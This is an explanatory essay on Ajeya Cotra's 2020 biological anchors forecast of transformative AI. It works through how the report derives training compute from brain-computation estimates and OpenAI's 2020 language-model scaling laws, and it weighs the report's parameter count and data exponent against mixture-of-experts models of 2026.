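# How the 2020 biological anchors report used language model scaling laws to estimate training compute

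## The 2020 report and the question it tried to answer

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", forecasts when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy. The forecast is based on an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this. Cotra wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on reducing existential risk from AI, among other things.

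Cotra wanted to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In terms of growth, she says TAI would cut the time the world economy takes to double from roughly 25 years today to about two and a half.

Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she presents the conclusions as her own. After an internal review, she posted the draft to LessWrong, an online forum, on 18 September (Cotra, 2020). In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numerical estimates as "very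 much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs on social media, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

The draft came as four online documents. Part 1 sets out the framework and estimates how much computation a transformative model would perform when it runs. Part 2 covers how much training data it would need. In Part 3 Cotra combines the two into a probability distribution over training compute, and in Part 4 she uses that distribution to estimate when such a model could be trained and answers objections. Spreadsheets and a Python notebook let readers enter their own numbers.

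Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help it decide what to fund. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Cotra said the most important threshold was whether anyone could make a convincing case for a chance in the tens of percent of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation would put more money into AI risk relative to other causes, and could bet on particular institutions and model designs. If the plausible dates were all 40 to 80 years away, slower work, such as programmes for high school students, would become more attractive.

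In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated the falling price of hardware. They predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that someone would still have to find a program like the brain's to run on that computer, which machine learning does through training. She regards her report as the first thorough public treatment of how much computation this training would require.

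So she asks in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, one general enough that many copies of it would set off the change. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. TAI could arrive earlier if several specialised models did the job together before any one model could, or later if suitable data and training environments were still missing when the compute became affordable.

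### Training, loss and power laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next example. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and its loss is high when it gave the actual word a low probability.

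A data point is one occasion on which the model gets feedback, and the computation needed for each one varies enormously. For a language model, a single word is enough. For a model that learns the video game StarCraft from wins and losses alone, a data point is a whole match of perhaps ten minutes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky reduces the cost of training to two factors, the size of the model and the cost of each try at the task.

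The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Brains and models work at different speeds, so Cotra compares the computation they perform per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to do as much of a task as a human does in one second. The research group Epoch AI quotes her example in its illustrated guide to the report. A person reads three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that used 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would perform about as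 many FLOP per subjective second as a human.

A power law is a rule of the form y = K × x^α, where K is a constant and α a fixed exponent. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by that factor raised to the power α, whatever the starting value of x. Let x be the number of parameters and y the number of data points needed to train them. With an exponent of 1, a model with 1,000 times more parameters needs 1,000 times more data. With an exponent of 0.8, it needs 1,000^0.8, or about 250 times more. For a model with a million times more parameters, the two exponents give 1,000,000 and about 63,000 times more data, so the gap between them grows from about fourfold to sixteenfold. An error in the exponent therefore causes a larger error in the data estimate the further one extrapolates, and Cotra extrapolates to a model well over a thousand times the size of GPT-3.

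### Four inputs

The forecast has four main components. The training compute requirement is the total FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Algorithmic progress lowers that requirement, and Cotra assumes it halves every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of hardware halves about every two and a half years. The amount a developer will spend on one training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. For each year, Cotra then calculates the probability that this budget would buy enough compute to meet the reduced requirement.

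The report's median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Epoch AI lists the probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and attributed most of the error to the report's estimate of algorithmic progress.

Cotra spent most of her effort on the training compute requirement, which was also the source of most of her uncertainty. She told Filan that her distribution for it spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

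### Six anchors

That wide spread comes from combining six hypotheses, which Cotra calls anchors. Each ties the requirement to a biological quantity. The table gives each anchor's median and weight from Part 3 and marks the ones that depend on a power law for data.

| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight | Uses the data rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | No |
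| Short horizon | Brain-based model size; data points of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | Brain-based computation; as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Yes |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based model size; data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Yes |
| Long horizon | Brain-based model size; data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | Yes |
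| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | No |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% | – |

Some later summaries give different weights. Epoch AI's, for instance, puts 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one, the reverse of the weights in Part 3.

Each anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation is roughly what that anchor estimates. She set the weights partly by starting with the largest estimate, evolution's, and working down. She gives a 90% probability that evolution's amount of computation or less would be enough, because machine learning already matches some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She treats the remaining 10% as no TAI this century. She gives an 80% probability that the long horizon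 anchor's amount or less would be enough.

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5%, for two reasons. First, existing models need far more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill. Second, if so little computation were enough, companies with money to spend would probably have trained a transformative model already. She also adjusts the distributions themselves for the second reason, ruling out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowering the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon's, and barely affects the others.

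Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise and drew nearly all the criticism. As a check, she weighted all six anchors equally, then did the same with only the three horizon anchors. The median hardly changed in either case, though weighting all six equally did change the probability of TAI within five or ten years.

Cotra calculates the lifetime and evolution anchors directly, without a parameter count or a number of data points. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. She raises this about a thousandfold, mainly because human-designed systems learn less efficiently than brains, and then adjusts for amounts of compute that were already affordable, which brings the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she estimates that all the nervous systems alive at a given time together performed 10²⁵ FLOP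 per second, and multiplies that by 10¹⁶ seconds.

### The formula

For the other four anchors Cotra computes the requirement as a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second when it runs, with a central value of 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, the subjective seconds of experience the model must process on average before feedback can show whether a small change to it helped or hurt.
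- K is the constant in the data rule, about 1,700 in the report's worked example.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which she infers from F and the proportions of existing networks.
- α is the data exponent, about 0.8, which rests in large part on OpenAI's 2020 language model results, as Cotra acknowledges in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

In the formula, K × P^α is the number of data points. Multiplying it by H gives the subjective seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives the FLOP.

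Cotra tries it on a modest case, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She supposes a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and takes one hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds, as the horizon. The data rule then requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, each an hour long, and the total comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP to the dollar that is $200 million, which in her view explains why nobody had done it. (The line as printed in Part 3 has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs. That would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP; the stated total fits 3 × 10⁹.)

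The same arithmetic with the central values for a transformative model gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, and so 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon. That makes 2 × 10³² FLOP at the midpoint of the short range (32 seconds) and 2 × 10³⁸ at the midpoint of the long range (about a year). Cotra's medians are lower, by a factor of about 20 for the short range and 2 for the long range. She fed whole probability distributions for F, P, K and α through the formula, so a hand calculation with single values may not match her figures. Epoch AI puts the centre of the short-horizon distribution at 10³², closer to the hand calculation than to the figure in Part 3.

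Model size affects the estimate of training compute in two ways. On Cotra's assumptions, a model that performs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second also has ten times as many parameters, and therefore needs 10^0.8, or about six times, as much data. Training it takes about 63 times as much compute, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of model size. Any error in estimating the brain's computation therefore nearly doubles, on a logarithmic scale, in the estimate of training compute.

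The short, medium and long horizon anchors differ only in H. Cotra calls them the neural network anchors. They carry 65% of the weight, and Karnofsky describes them as driving most of the report's aggregate timelines. The genome anchor keeps the same F but replaces P with 7.5 × 10⁸, one parameter for each byte of the human genome, and sets the horizon between one and 32 subjective years. It uses the same rule and exponent to calculate the number of data points. An exponent measured largely on text prediction therefore affects four anchors that together carry 75% of the forecast's weight.

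The genome anchor requires hardly any extrapolation, because models of its size, 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, already existed in 2020. Cotra points out that uncertainty about the scaling exponent therefore widens its distribution less than it does for the neural network anchors, which apply the scaling law to a model far larger than any on which researchers had measured it.

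## From the brain's computation to a parameter count

Cotra derives two of the formula's inputs, F and the parameter count P, from an estimate of the human brain's computation. She multiplies that estimate by ten to get F, then divides F by the ratio of computation to parameters typical of existing neural networks to get P.

### The brain estimate

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons.

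The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP covers a simple model of the signal's effect, and the rest leaves room for complications. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which gives the same range across 10¹¹ neurons.

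In a shorter version of the argument, Cotra told Filan that a synapse performs 1 to 10 FLOP each time it fires, about once a second, and that synapses outnumber neurons a thousand to one. Computation inside neurons would therefore dominate the total only if each neuron required over a thousand times as much computation as each synapse. This gives a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which ten V100 graphics chips, at about $10,000 each, could in principle perform in 2020.

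Carlsmith's other methods gave a wider range of estimates. One starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while using an older estimate of the retina by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was an under 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates, and that neuroscientists still could not reproduce the full behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

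He asked how much computing power would be enough, not how much is necessary. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to span the river, but someone might manage with far fewer.

### Why Cotra adds a factor of ten

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, explains in a summary posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* that setting F equal to the brain's computation ignores what programmers have learned over time. A forecaster who did this in 1980 would have arrived at the same 10¹⁵ as one in 2020. Cotra therefore needed to know how efficiently the neural networks of 2020 used their computation compared with brains.

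Cotra first compared other products of evolution with human designs that do similar jobs. Eyes have more effective resolution than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano found that human designs tend to be two to three orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones on energy use. Cotra then compared models with animals. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated, with GPT-3 somewhat ahead of the bee. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was baffled by this comparison in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and asked what the bee and AlphaStar were supposed to be equally impressive at.

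On the other hand, evolution shaped the brain for many tasks that an economically useful model could skip, and Cotra guessed that this saves an order of magnitude. She weighed that saving against a penalty of a couple of orders of magnitude and settled on a net increase of one order of magnitude, which makes F equal to 10¹⁶. She also widened the distribution considerably.

The comparisons with cameras and leaves may not solve the 1980 problem. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that the gap between a dialysis machine and a kidney has little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Most of the comparisons would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later, whereas Shah had presumed that an earlier analysis would have found a larger gap. If Schneider-Joseph is right, only the comparison between models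 and animals reflects 2020 algorithms, and it depends on a subjective judgement of how clever a bee is. Dropping the factor of ten would lower the training estimate about 63-fold.

### From F to P

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a simple feedforward network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per pass, so the network performs 2 FLOP per parameter. Image networks perform more FLOP per parameter because they apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture. Cotra gives a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass for typical designs.

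She then asks how many passes a model working at human speed would make each second, and answers 0.1 to 10, for three reasons:

- Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters correspond to synapses, the model should use each one about that often.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four and type slightly more than one. A model that handles one token (a word or part of a word) per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
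- People react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and top video game players in closer to 100. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with an F of 10¹⁶ would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10¹⁵, the figure Alexander uses in his retelling. Cotra chooses a lower value because she expects researchers to get as much computation as they can out of each parameter, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. To get P, she shifts her whole distribution for F down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, which centres P on 3 × 10¹⁴. She adds no uncertainty for the ratio, although her own range for it covers four orders of magnitude, so the spread of P comes entirely from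 the spread of F.

Cotra describes the resulting parameter count as slightly smaller than the brain's synapse count. The estimate is about 1,700 times GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

### Sparse models

Cotra acknowledges that the ratio describes how people were building networks in 2020. Her first counterexample is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which combined an enormous search with a set of tuned parameters for judging positions, and so used more computation per parameter. Her own genome anchor goes further in that direction. It has 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters and an F of 10¹⁶, or about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. GShard, a 2020 Google model, uses less computation per parameter than the ratio implies. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are unused on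 any given pass.

By 2026 large developers had widely adopted the mixture-of-experts design. V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them (3%) for each token, according to *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The table shows how this changes Cotra's ratio, assuming 3.5 tokens per subjective second and 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, and leaving out some smaller costs.

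| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | FLOP per subjective second | FLOP per parameter per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | All | 1.2 × 10¹² | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 |
| Cotra's central case | 3 × 10¹⁴ | All | 10¹⁶ | 30 |

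Cotra expected developers to raise the ratio of computation to parameters, but the ratio is lower in V4-Pro, which has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 and does less than a third of the computation per token.

This leaves it unclear which number should go into the formula as P. A dense network uses all its parameters on every pass, but V4-Pro has more than 30 times as many in total as it uses. At V4-Pro's ratio, an F of 10¹⁶ corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters in total, some 150 times Cotra's figure, and by her data rule the model would need over 50 times as much data. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If P is instead held at 3 × 10¹⁴ because that is close to the synapse count, F comes out at about 6 × 10¹³, less than a hundredth of the value Cotra derived from the brain.

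### Fixing the size in advance

A deeper objection, whichever ratio one uses, is that Cotra's neural network anchors set the size of a transformative model without first considering what models of different sizes can do. Smaller models may become much more capable before anyone can afford to train one that large, but this would not change F or P as she derives them. Her use of Carlsmith's work shows the weakness, because she centres her estimate of the required computation on his estimate of a sufficient amount.

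Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, puts its diameter at 220 miles, and concludes that people will travel through space once they can build ships that size.

One defence is that the brain is less wasteful than the analogy suggests. Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that at least some tasks occupy most of the brain and that the brain performs them about as efficiently as possible. For those tasks, the brain's computation would be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Even if it is true, the defence also assumes that transformative AI has to perform at least one of those tasks. A model could plausibly speed up research and industry greatly without matching people at, say, controlling a body in a cluttered room.

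In a discussion under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, one commenter argues that a brain storing much less than 10¹⁴ bytes could still need about as many synapses as it has, because circuits that run fast and efficiently are never also the ones that store information most compactly. The commenter is replying to the suggestion that a much smaller model might be enough, since the brain may store far less information than its synapse count implies.

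Cotra makes a more modest claim. She treats brain size as a reasonable starting assumption, with several orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. She never says that a smaller model could not be transformative, though she thought a very much smaller one improbable. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she called a transformative model that runs on only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second "quite unlikely", because it would make our designs much more efficient than those natural selection found. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. Carlsmith's estimate fits that use well, since an amount of computation that is probably enough makes a natural upper bound.

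The models of 2026 allow a partial test. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, but 虎嗅网 cites an industry estimate that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion. DeepSeek plans a model of the same size, and ByteDance is training one that may reach 10 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, 8 trillion total parameters is about halfway from GPT-3 to Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴. Developers evidently still find size worth paying for. 虎嗅网 attributes the renewed race for size to agents, which have to be good at all of searching, writing code and using tools over long tasks, and so benefit from a model with wider knowledge. That gives the defence some support.

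V4-Pro, however, needs only 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second to run. That is about 30,000 times below Cotra's central F and within the range she thought quite unlikely to be enough. Even if Mythos 5 has 8 trillion parameters and uses them all for every token, it performs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, 180 times below her central F. These figures assume that the models process tokens at human reading speed. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the computation per second of equivalent human work. But V4-Pro would have to process about 100,000 tokens per subjective second to reach the central F of 10¹⁶.

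No model has yet transformed the economy in Cotra's sense, and the remaining tasks may need a brain-sized network, so the comparison cannot show that 10¹⁶ is too high. But early in 2026 Astral Codex Ten described frontier models as close to handling tasks that take a person a full day, and those models used a small fraction of the brain's estimated computation.

Under Cotra's formula, a transformative model with V4-Pro's size that took as much compute to run would need more than six orders of magnitude less training compute than her central estimate for the same horizon. Her F assumes the methods of 2020. She allowed for algorithmic progress separately, but she capped the total saving in training compute at one to five orders of magnitude, which would not cover this gap.

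## The data exponent taken from the 2020 scaling laws

To turn 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters into an amount of training data, Cotra needed values for the exponent α and the constant K. Her main evidence came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), in which a team at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss falls as the model, the dataset and the computing budget grow. Dario Amodei, one of Cotra's two technical advisers, guided the team throughout.

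"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" supports two rules for how data should grow with model size, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.37. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is close to the higher value.

### What the experiments measured

The team trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, on about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection of 23 billion.

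To isolate the effect of size, the team trained models of many sizes on all the text until the loss had almost stopped falling. To isolate the effect of data, they took one design, with about 700 million parameters, and trained it on smaller and smaller subsets, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving. A power law fitted both sets of results:

L(P) = (P₀ / P)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

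L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. P₀ and D₀ are constants that depend on how one divides text into tokens. Both exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that varying the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold, while holding the number of parameters fixed, changed the loss by only a few percent. This helps Cotra because she describes her transformative model by its size and says almost nothing about its design.

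### The overfitting rule

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new text. Larger models can do this more easily, so they need more data to prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues combined their two laws into a single formula and fitted all its constants together, which moved the data exponent from 0.095 to 0.103:

L(P, D) = [(P₀ / P)^0.74 + D₀ / D]^0.103

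The exponent 0.74 is 0.076 divided by 0.103. The term containing P is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term containing D is the part due to limited data. If the model grows but the data doesn't, the size term shrinks until the data term makes up nearly all of the sum, and further growth barely reduces the loss. To keep the two terms in proportion, D has to grow as P^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data.

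For the constant, the team had to decide how much overfitting to tolerate. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by roughly 0.02, so they asked for enough data to keep the penalty from overfitting within about 2%. In the formula, the penalty reaches 2% when the data term is about 21% of the size term, because 1.21^0.103 is 1.02. With the fitted values of 6.4 × 10¹³ for P₀ and 1.8 × 10¹³ for D₀, the requirement becomes

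D ≥ 5,000 × P^0.74

A model with a billion parameters would need about 23 billion tokens, which was all the text the scaling laws team had, so only their largest models were short of data.

The exponent is not reliable to two decimal places. Dividing 0.076 by the separately measured 0.095 gives 0.80 rather than 0.74, and 0.80 happens to be Cotra's central value. Using 0.80 instead of 0.74 doubles the data estimate when extrapolating from the team's largest model to one with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is 200,000 times larger. The fit also relies on a narrow range of data. The combined formula failed on the smallest subset, which the model got through in 40 updates, and the remaining datasets spanned less than three orders of magnitude.

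### The compute-optimal rule

The overfitting rule suits a developer who has a fixed amount of text and can train for as long as they like. For a developer with plenty of text but a fixed computing budget, Kaplan and colleagues found that it was best to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off, because larger models learn more from each token.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the network and four to work out the adjustments. The total, C, is therefore about 6 × P × D. For each budget the team looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss, and this grew as C^0.73. Since P × D has to grow in line with C, the data grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much data. Turning the first relation round gives C ∝ P^(1/0.73), and so

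D ∝ P^(0.27/0.73) = P^0.37

This exponent is uncertain too. The team also fitted a formula for how loss falls during training, and its constants give the best split of compute between model size and data without a search through the runs. By this calculation, size grows as C^0.68 and data as C^0.32. The team considered this a close match, but dividing the data exponent by the size exponent gives 0.46 rather than 0.37.

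The compute-optimal rule cannot hold indefinitely if the team's other results are also correct. They expected the loss on the compute-optimal path to fall in proportion to 1/C^0.050. But the data on that path grows only as C^0.27, and their law for limited data implies that the loss can then fall no faster than 1/C^0.026. At some compute budget, the predicted loss must therefore drop below the minimum that the data allows, and beyond that point data has to grow faster than P^0.37.

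The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* explains this by saying that extra parameters make the loss fall faster towards its minimum and also lower the minimum. As models get bigger, the gain in speed disappears and only the lower minimum remains, so each increase in size helps less.

Daniel Dewey preferred the combined formula because he thought it more likely to hold for very large models. In *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which draws heavily on Cotra's work, he used it to find the best balance between size and data. He imagined dividing P by some factor x and multiplying D by the same x, which leaves the cost of training unchanged. If the balance is already the best one, a tiny change in x makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = 1 gives

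D = (1/r) × (D₀ / P₀^r) × P^r

where r is the ratio of the two loss exponents, 0.74. Data again grows as P^0.74, even though Dewey was minimising loss for a fixed amount of compute. The two exponents therefore do not come only from asking different questions. They also come from using different formulas for the loss.

With the team's fitted values, Dewey's equation becomes roughly D = 1,600 × P^0.74. For GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters, it gives about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, the number OpenAI used. In a similar check, Dewey started from GPT-3's training compute and got 1.27 × 10¹¹ parameters. He pointed out that he expected a reasonable fit because OpenAI had used these scaling laws to plan GPT-3.

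The conflict between the laws is a good reason to prefer an exponent near 0.74 for a model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. If Cotra had used 0.37, her data estimate would have been far lower.

### How Cotra arrived at 0.8

In Part 2 of the report, Cotra started from learning theory, where many results imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters. Each parameter is an unknown that the data must determine, so doubling the parameters should about double the number of examples needed. Proportional growth means an exponent of 1, which she treated as a weak starting assumption and then adjusted based on experiments.

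Cotra also considered *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 Baidu study of several kinds of supervised learning, including language modelling. It implied an exponent of 1.39, so a model ten times larger would need about 25 times as much data. She gave this result less weight for two reasons. The Baidu researchers looked for the smallest dataset that a model of a given size could not overfit, whereas she wanted to know how much data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They also left out regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did use one such technique, randomly switching off 10% of the network's units during training, but they warned that they had not tuned it for each size of dataset.

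For each exponent, the table shows an extrapolation from GPT-3, which was trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, to a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

| Exponent | Basis | Data points needed | Data points per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | OpenAI, compute-optimal rule | 5 × 10¹² | 0.02 |
| 0.74 | OpenAI, overfitting rule | 7 × 10¹³ | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Cotra's central value | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 |
| 1 | Learning theory | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 |
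| 1.39 | Baidu | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 31 |

Training compute is proportional to the number of data points, so choosing an exponent of 0.74 instead of 0.37 multiplies compute by 16. The values in the whole table span a factor of about 2,000.

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is the middle of a wide distribution. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that data should grow in proportion to model size. nostalgebraist at first expected this to change the forecast, but after checking page 39 of Part 2 he thought it less relevant, because Cotra had already given substantial probability to exponents of 1 and above. Dewey let the exponent range from 0.5 to 1.

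A wide distribution seems right because the measurements disagree so much. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that published exponents often differ greatly from the theoretical value of 1 and concludes that many are probably wrong, even though world-class teams ran the experiments.

To set K, Cotra looked at the data existing language models used. K also includes the number of passes a model makes over the same data, which she expected to be close to one and did not model separately. She found that fitting the rule instead to reinforcement learning systems, which learn by acting and receiving rewards, could change the result by about a factor of ten.

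Cotra's worked example uses a K of 1,700, close to the 1,600 in Dewey's version of the rule, but Dewey's version uses an exponent of 0.74. At GPT-3's size, raising the exponent to 0.8 without lowering K increases the data requirement about fivefold.

### The rule at four sizes

With α at 0.8, the number of data points per parameter falls as models get larger:

| Model | Parameters | Data points from 1,700 × P^0.8 | Data points per parameter |
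|---|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 28 |
| Video-game learner | 3 × 10⁹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 22 |
| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 10 |
| Transformative model | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |

Only GPT-3 can be compared with a real training run. OpenAI trained it on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, less than a fifth of the number the rule gives. Cotra calculates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. At the same pace, reading 6.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens would take more than six million years.

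If the exponent stays at 0.8 and K is chosen to match GPT-3, K is about 300 and the transformative model needs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ data points. Cotra's lower medians for training compute also imply fewer data points than K = 1,700 does. Dividing her short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP by F and by 32 seconds gives about 3 × 10¹³ data points, and readers of Part 2 have quoted medians of 1 × 10¹³ and 2.2 × 10¹³. Her long-horizon median implies more, about 3 × 10¹⁴. So 1,700 is better read as a round figure for illustration than as her best estimate of K.

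### The video game and the genome

Cotra introduced the video-game example to explain why meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning new skills by itself, had achieved so little by 2020. She thought the models were too small and got feedback over too short a span of experience. She assumed that a network much smaller than a mouse's brain could not meta-learn, so she chose one between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points of one hour each, or about seven million years of play, and would cost about $200 million.

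Cotra then argued that the same example was substantial evidence against the genome anchor, which assumes that the amount of training depends on the size of the genome rather than the size of the brain. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so under this hypothesis 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters should be enough to learn new video games. Assuming one hour-long data point per parameter, she put the cost at $2.25 million, although the factors she lists multiply to $2.7 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, but nobody had trained such a model despite various attempts.

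But Cotra's rule requires 28 data points per parameter at 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, not one, which raises the cost to about $77 million. The genome-sized model has a quarter as many parameters as the ordinary network, and with an exponent of 0.8 that makes it only three times cheaper to train. If it is unsurprising that nobody had tried at $200 million, it is not very surprising at $77 million. Most of the force of Cotra's argument comes from the switch to a more generous data rule.

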